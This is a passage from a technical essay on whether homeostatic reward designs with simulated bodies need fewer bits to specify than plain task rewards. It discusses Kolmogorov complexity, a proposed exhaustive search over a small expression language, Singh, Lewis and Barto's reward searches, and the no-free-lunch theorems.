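The prediction is false as stated, because a designer can add a second thermometer that the system never uses, which raises the total without affecting the test. The claim has to be about the shortest design of each kind.

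Those two designs needn't produce the same reward over external histories. Many different rewards pass a typical test, and a body might make a simple one available that a task designer would never have considered. But once somebody has found it, the task designer can usually write it too. For example, a counter that loses a point at every step and regains points at the dock works the same way as a battery. If the language allows such counters, the shortest homeostatic design can't be shorter than the shortest task reward by more than the constant c.

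In the other direction, if the rules accept the memory register that holds the latest reward as a homeostatic design, adding a few instructions makes any bounded task reward homeostatic, apart from the adjustments needed when episodes end. The two shortest total description lengths then differ by at most a constant, so the equality is also nearly a theorem. In a general-purpose language, however, that constant may be larger than the description length of either toy reward.

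If the rules exclude the register, the homeostatic designer has to add a genuine regulated variable even for a task unrelated to one, which could make the total much higher. The equality can therefore be tested only after the experimenter has fixed a language, defined what counts as a body, and chosen how many bits of difference to ignore.

### Why a shorter design proves so little

Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a computer can approach Kolmogorov complexity from above. It can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when, because a shorter program may still be running.

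Mathematical proof has limits here too. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any axioms that prove nothing false and whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number L such that the axioms can't prove that any particular text has a complexity above L. If there were no such L, a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that shows K(x) > L for some x, and print that x. If the program takes 10,000 bits apart from the number L, then with L = 10,050 its total length is about 10,022 bits. A program of that length would then print a text proved to need more than 10,050 bits, which is a contradiction. Almost every text of a million random bits has a complexity above 10,050, but the axioms can't prove this for any of them.

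The problem also applies to rewards, because Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of the task complexity that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define. At a few hundred bits, the toy rewards are probably too short for Chaitin's theorem to matter, but proving a minimum length would take a prohibitive amount of work. Showing that no program shorter than 173 bits passes the target test would require ruling out about 2¹⁷³ candidates, some of which may run forever.

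Suppose the shortest known task reward takes 173 bits and someone finds a body and drive that take 120 bits together. If c is 20 bits, the task designer can copy the body and drive into a task reward that takes 140 bits, so the 173-bit reward wasn't the shortest. This doesn't establish that the homeostatic design is shorter than the best task reward, because nobody knows what the best one is. If c is more than 53 bits, the copied version takes more than 173 bits, so the discovery doesn't show that a shorter task reward exists.

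### A search small enough to finish

An experimenter can avoid these obstacles by using a language that cannot express loops. Every expression in it finishes running, and only finitely many exist up to a given length, so a computer can try them all. The result is exact only for that language.

For example, a language could have 16 symbols at 4 bits each:

- five operations: add, subtract, multiply, the distance between two values, and one that turns positive values into 1 and all others into 0
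- the robot's column and row, and two markers that equal 1 at the dock and in the hot zone respectively
- charge and temperature
- five fixed numbers

Each expression gives a penalty that the robot tries to keep low. There are about 5.6 million valid expressions of up to seven symbols. If a processor takes one second to find the best policy for each, a hundred processors would finish in about 16 hours. With up to nine symbols, there would be about 750 million expressions, which would take the same processors about three months.

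The usual target test is unsuitable here because both robots would need a simulated battery and thermometer to take it, so the complexity of specifying this body would cancel out in the comparison. The test should instead be defined without the body. On an 8 × 8 floor, for instance, a robot might pass if, from at least 95% of the cool cells, it reaches the dock within 25 steps and enters at most one hot cell. The body is then needed only for the reward, so its full specification counts toward the reward's complexity.

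The task designer can write "heat marker minus dock marker", which takes three symbols, or 12 bits. The homeostatic designer needs seven symbols for a drive with two setpoints and equal weights, and another 18 for the rules that update charge and temperature, for a total of 25 symbols, or 100 bits.

A less natural body takes far fewer bits to specify. It has a single variable that rises by 1 at the dock and falls by 1 in each hot cell, with a setpoint slightly above its starting level. Its update rule takes five symbols and its drive three, or 32 bits in total. This variable depends on everything the robot has done, as a real battery's charge does, but it is also close to a running score. The plain register takes 24 bits. The experimenter has to decide before the search which of these count as bodies.

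The search should cover bodies as well as rewards, since the claim is about their combined length. A plot can show the best success rate at or below each length, with one curve for rewards without body variables and another for homeostatic designs, counting the length of the body.

If the experimenter decides to ignore differences of up to 8 bits, the equality predicts that the two curves will reach 95% within 8 bits of each other across floors. The prediction fails if the homeostatic curve regularly reaches 95% much later, because the body then adds to the total, or much earlier, because the body then saves more bits than it adds. An earlier arrival would need a further check, because the task designer has no counters in this small language and the saving might disappear once both sides can use them. If one curve never reaches 95%, the experimenter can conclude only that the shortest design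 of that kind is longer than the search limit.

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) applied a similar approach to policies instead of rewards. He wrote policies in a small language, estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each by compressing its program, and compared this with the reward the policy earned. He starts from the idea that an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it. An experimenter could likewise count how many rewards of each length pass, which would show whether one side's result came from a single lucky expression.

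### Searches over thousands of rewards

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) is the nearest precedent for searching over rewards themselves. Singh, Lewis and Barto separated an agent's reward from its fitness, a score for its whole life. They defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness over a set of worlds, and searched for it by brute force.

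The first world Singh and colleagues used was Hungry Thirsty, which Booth and colleagues later gave to human designers. The agent lived for 75,000 steps instead of 200, and its fitness was again the number of steps it spent not hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each again made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither.

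Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

All 3,240 rewards depended only on the agent's internal condition, but the best one isn't a drive. A drive is lowest when every need is met, whereas this reward gives more for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. This difference may mean little because agents are rarely fed for more than a step, which is why Singh and colleagues leave the fed states out of their analysis of thirst.

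In the second world, two boxes stood in random corners of the grid. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and no food appeared in the first half. The best reward penalised a hungry agent by 0.01 when a box was half-open and by 0.05 otherwise. Agents therefore practised opening boxes during the first half and could use that skill to get food in the second.

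*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, added a foraging world. A worm appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent could see the worm only when they were in the same cell. The reward depended on whether the agent had just eaten and how long it had been since it last took the same action in the same state.

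| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

Because the overall scale of the reward doesn't matter, specifying the best reward took only one more number than specifying the reward for eating. But the best reward also needed a record of when the agent had last taken each action in each state, which someone has to write code to keep. An enumeration test would have to count that record as part of the specification, just as it counts a simulated battery.

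These searches don't settle the conservation claim, because Singh and colleagues ranked rewards by fitness, not length. Within each of the 2009 searches, every reward is a table with the same number of entries. Picking any reward, good or bad, takes about 11.7 bits when there are 3,240 candidates and about 15.7 bits when there are 54,000. The closest thing to a curve of fitness against length comes from the Hungry Thirsty search, in which fitness rose as Singh and colleagues increased the number of free numbers in the reward from one (a positive reward for not being hungry, zero otherwise) to two and then to four.

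Even that rise is partly due to a weak learner. The reward with one free number did very poorly, although Booth and colleagues later found that their algorithms could learn from a reward of this kind. Singh and colleagues suspect that their agents needed negative rewards to explore. The agents began with value estimates near zero, so a penalty for hunger made untried actions look better than tried ones. Going from one free number to two only rescales the reward and adds a constant, which can't change the best policy when the agent's life never ends.

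Singh and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with a long enough life, an unchanging world and a suitable algorithm would learn the best policy from the simple reward for eating. The extra terms make up for short lives and for agents' inability to see or model their world properly. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of an internal reward as part of designing an agent with these limits. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the objective reward, which the designer uses to judge the agent, from the reward the designer builds into it.

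An enumeration test should therefore run twice, once with exact planning and once with a fixed learning algorithm. If the shortest reward that passes is homeostatic only in the second run, then the homeostatic reward saves bits for the designer by helping that algorithm learn. That would be a real advantage, but a better algorithm might remove it.

For longer rewards, designers can use search methods that don't try every candidate. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the better ones. His evolved rewards beat the best one from the 2009 search in Hungry Thirsty, and did slightly better when they could also use the agent's position. Adding two or four irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little. A follow-up, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggests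 that reward search is most useful when agents face many different worlds, changing worlds or short lives. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture* replaces exhaustive search with gradient-based learning, because trying every reward limits the problems researchers can study. These methods can find a short reward that passes, but they can't show that no shorter one exists.

### The choice of language and the missed cost

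An obvious objection to the enumeration test is that the choice of symbols determines the result. If the experimenter replaces the two markers in the 16-symbol language with two more fixed numbers, each designer has to describe the dock and the hot zone by column and row, and the task penalty grows from 3 symbols to 23.

| Total bits, for designs written by hand | Task penalty | Drive with the one-variable body | Drive with battery and thermometer |
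|---|---|---|---|
| With markers, body counted | 12 | 32 | 100 |
| With markers, body free | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Without markers, body counted | 92 | 116 | 184 |
| Without markers, body free | 92 | 12 | 28 |

If the body's description is included in the length, removing the markers adds 80 or 84 bits to every design, because the map has to be described either way, and the order stays the same. If the body is left out, removing the markers makes the homeostatic designs look far shorter, because the map is now in the body's update rules, which are not counted. The word "outsourced" fits this case best. None of these designs comes from a search, so all the lengths are upper bounds, and the homeostatic ones could shrink the most because they contain more parts.

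Two languages are too few to settle the matter. The experimenter could ask people on both sides of the dispute to propose several languages each, then run the same search in all of them. If the homeostatic total is higher in nearly every language, that is good evidence against the equality. If the higher total varies between the two systems from language to language, the difference depends on the language, and the claim can't be settled in general for rewards this short.

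Critics may also object that the count missed something, such as the work of inventing the battery. The experimenter should publish the accounting boundary before the search, along with the languages, the learning algorithm, the limits on what counts as a body and the tolerance in bits. If critics later find an omission, they can propose a new boundary, apply it to both designs and repeat the test on new floors. Adding items to one side until the totals match would make the prediction impossible to test again.

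### What the no-free-lunch theorems conserve

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, describe a well-known case in which something really is conserved. They show that all methods of searching for good values of an unknown function do equally well when averaged over all possible functions, provided they never check the same point twice.

For example, if each of three points has a value of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Any method that checks two points finds a 1 in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to choose the second point, so all such methods do equally well on average over the eight functions. But if the first point always has the value 1, only four functions are possible. A method that starts at that point always succeeds, while a method that checks the other two points succeeds in only three of the four.

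Description length follows a similar law. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if texts come from a computable probability distribution f, their average Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy of f and exceeds it by at most K(f) plus a constant. Suppose a job is a complete table of moves for the 256 cells of the original floor, and every table is equally likely. The entropy is then 512 bits, so no language can bring the average description length below 512 bits, even if it has a word for "battery".

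Designers don't want every table equally often, though. Suppose there are four jobs. Giving each a code of the same length takes 2 bits per job. A language with a special word for "stay charged" might use 1 bit for that job and 2, 3 and 3 bits for the others. If the jobs are equally common, the average rises to 2.25 bits. If designers want "stay charged" 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the average falls to 1.5 bits.

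The experimenter could run the enumeration test on both kinds of collection. For jobs drawn at random from all possible tables, a body shouldn't shorten the average specification. For jobs that people actually give robots, many of which require the machine to stay charged, cool and undamaged, words for internal variables could shorten it. Since a task reward can use those words too, the experimenter would also have to check whether the shortest rewards for these jobs have setpoints or only mention the battery.
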